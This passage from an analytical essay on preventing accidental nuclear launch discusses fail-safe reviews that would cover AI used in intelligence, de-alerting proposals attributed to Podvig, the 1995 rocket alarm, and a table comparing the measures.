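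The Chinese ship raises the same problem of scope. The chatbot was part of ordinary intelligence work, so a review limited to nuclear command would have missed it. Williams wants reviews to also cover AI used for intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, since it can influence how leaders interpret a warning. That makes the reviews much larger. Developers may also replace a model soon after reviewers finish testing it, so a review every ten years would be too rare.

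It is hard to say how well such reviews work, because governments keep most of the findings secret and successful repairs leave no accident to study. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 had different causes, which suggests that examining only the most recent fault is not enough. An independent team might have found the weakness behind the 1980 alarms before it caused them.

### Lower alert levels

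Lowering alert levels, or de-alerting, makes nuclear forces slower to launch, so that leaders cannot act quickly on a false alarm that gets past the measures above. For example, a country could remove warheads from its missiles or keep its submarines out of range of their targets.

Podvig argued in 2004 that governments had made taking missiles off high alert harder than necessary by assuming that they would need to inspect each other's forces. A missile that cannot launch promptly cannot be launched because of a false alarm, even if no other country can verify its condition. He also thought that visible measures could be dangerous because, in a crisis, each side could see the other returning missiles to readiness and hurry to do the same.

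He therefore preferred measures the other side could not detect. The United States and Russia could publicly commit to lowering the readiness of part of their arsenals without giving details that would let anyone monitor it. Each could later extend the practice to more weapons without waiting for the other.

The main objection is that slower forces weaken deterrence. An enemy might destroy missiles in their silos before they could launch, and so might find a surprise attack more tempting. Undetectable measures answer part of this objection, because an attacker who cannot tell which missiles are ready has to assume that all of them are. But spies might discover measures hidden from inspectors, and the attacker would then know which forces were vulnerable. A government could also quietly abandon its commitment in a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. If only part of the arsenal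 is slower, leaders can still launch the rest by mistake.

The effect of lowering alert levels depends on which country does it. If Russia's missiles had needed hours to launch in 1995, the rocket would have fallen into the sea before anyone could respond, whatever Yeltsin believed. If the United States had secretly kept its submarines far from Russia, the radar crew would have been just as worried, because they would not have known. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping submarines far away cuts the median risk of a mistaken launch by two-thirds because the other side has more time to decide. In practice, leaders would take that time only if they believed the submarines were far away. Podvig is right that a country can protect others from its own mistakes without inspections, but reducing the other side's fear requires evidence that it trusts.

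A lower alert level would have removed the greatest danger in 1995 if Russia's leaders were prepared to launch on warning. It would have made little difference if they would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, as Podvig believes, because the rocket could not have caused a launch anyway. Russia's 2020 and 2024 doctrines make the possibility of launch on warning more relevant today, but they also suggest that Moscow has little interest in forces that take longer to launch.

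### The measures compared

| Measure | Link it repairs | Evidence that it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 US-Soviet agreement | Tells the other side about missile tests in advance | No reported disruption in 38 years; effect on false alarms unknown | Research rockets and other countries' launches |
| Notices to ships and aircraft | Warn of a danger area | Norway issued them in 1995, and they did not prevent the alarm | Need not name the hazard or reach radar crews |
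| Joint Data Exchange Center and the December 2000 agreement | Help officers identify a rocket before or during its flight | None; neither came into use | Whether officers would trust the data in a crisis |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Spreads launch notices to many countries | Uneven compliance; notices are confidential | Research rockets, and China's absence |
| Promises of human control | Keep a machine from deciding on nuclear use | People stopped past false alarms, but people also passed on the errors of 1995 and 2026 | Whether the person deciding can check the evidence |
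| Fail-safe reviews | Find weak links before an alarm | Little public evidence | Systems outside the review, and software that changes afterwards |
| Lower alert levels | Prevent a quick launch after a false alarm | Follows from how the weapons work; size of the benefit rests on models | Vulnerable silos, and a return to high alert in a crisis |
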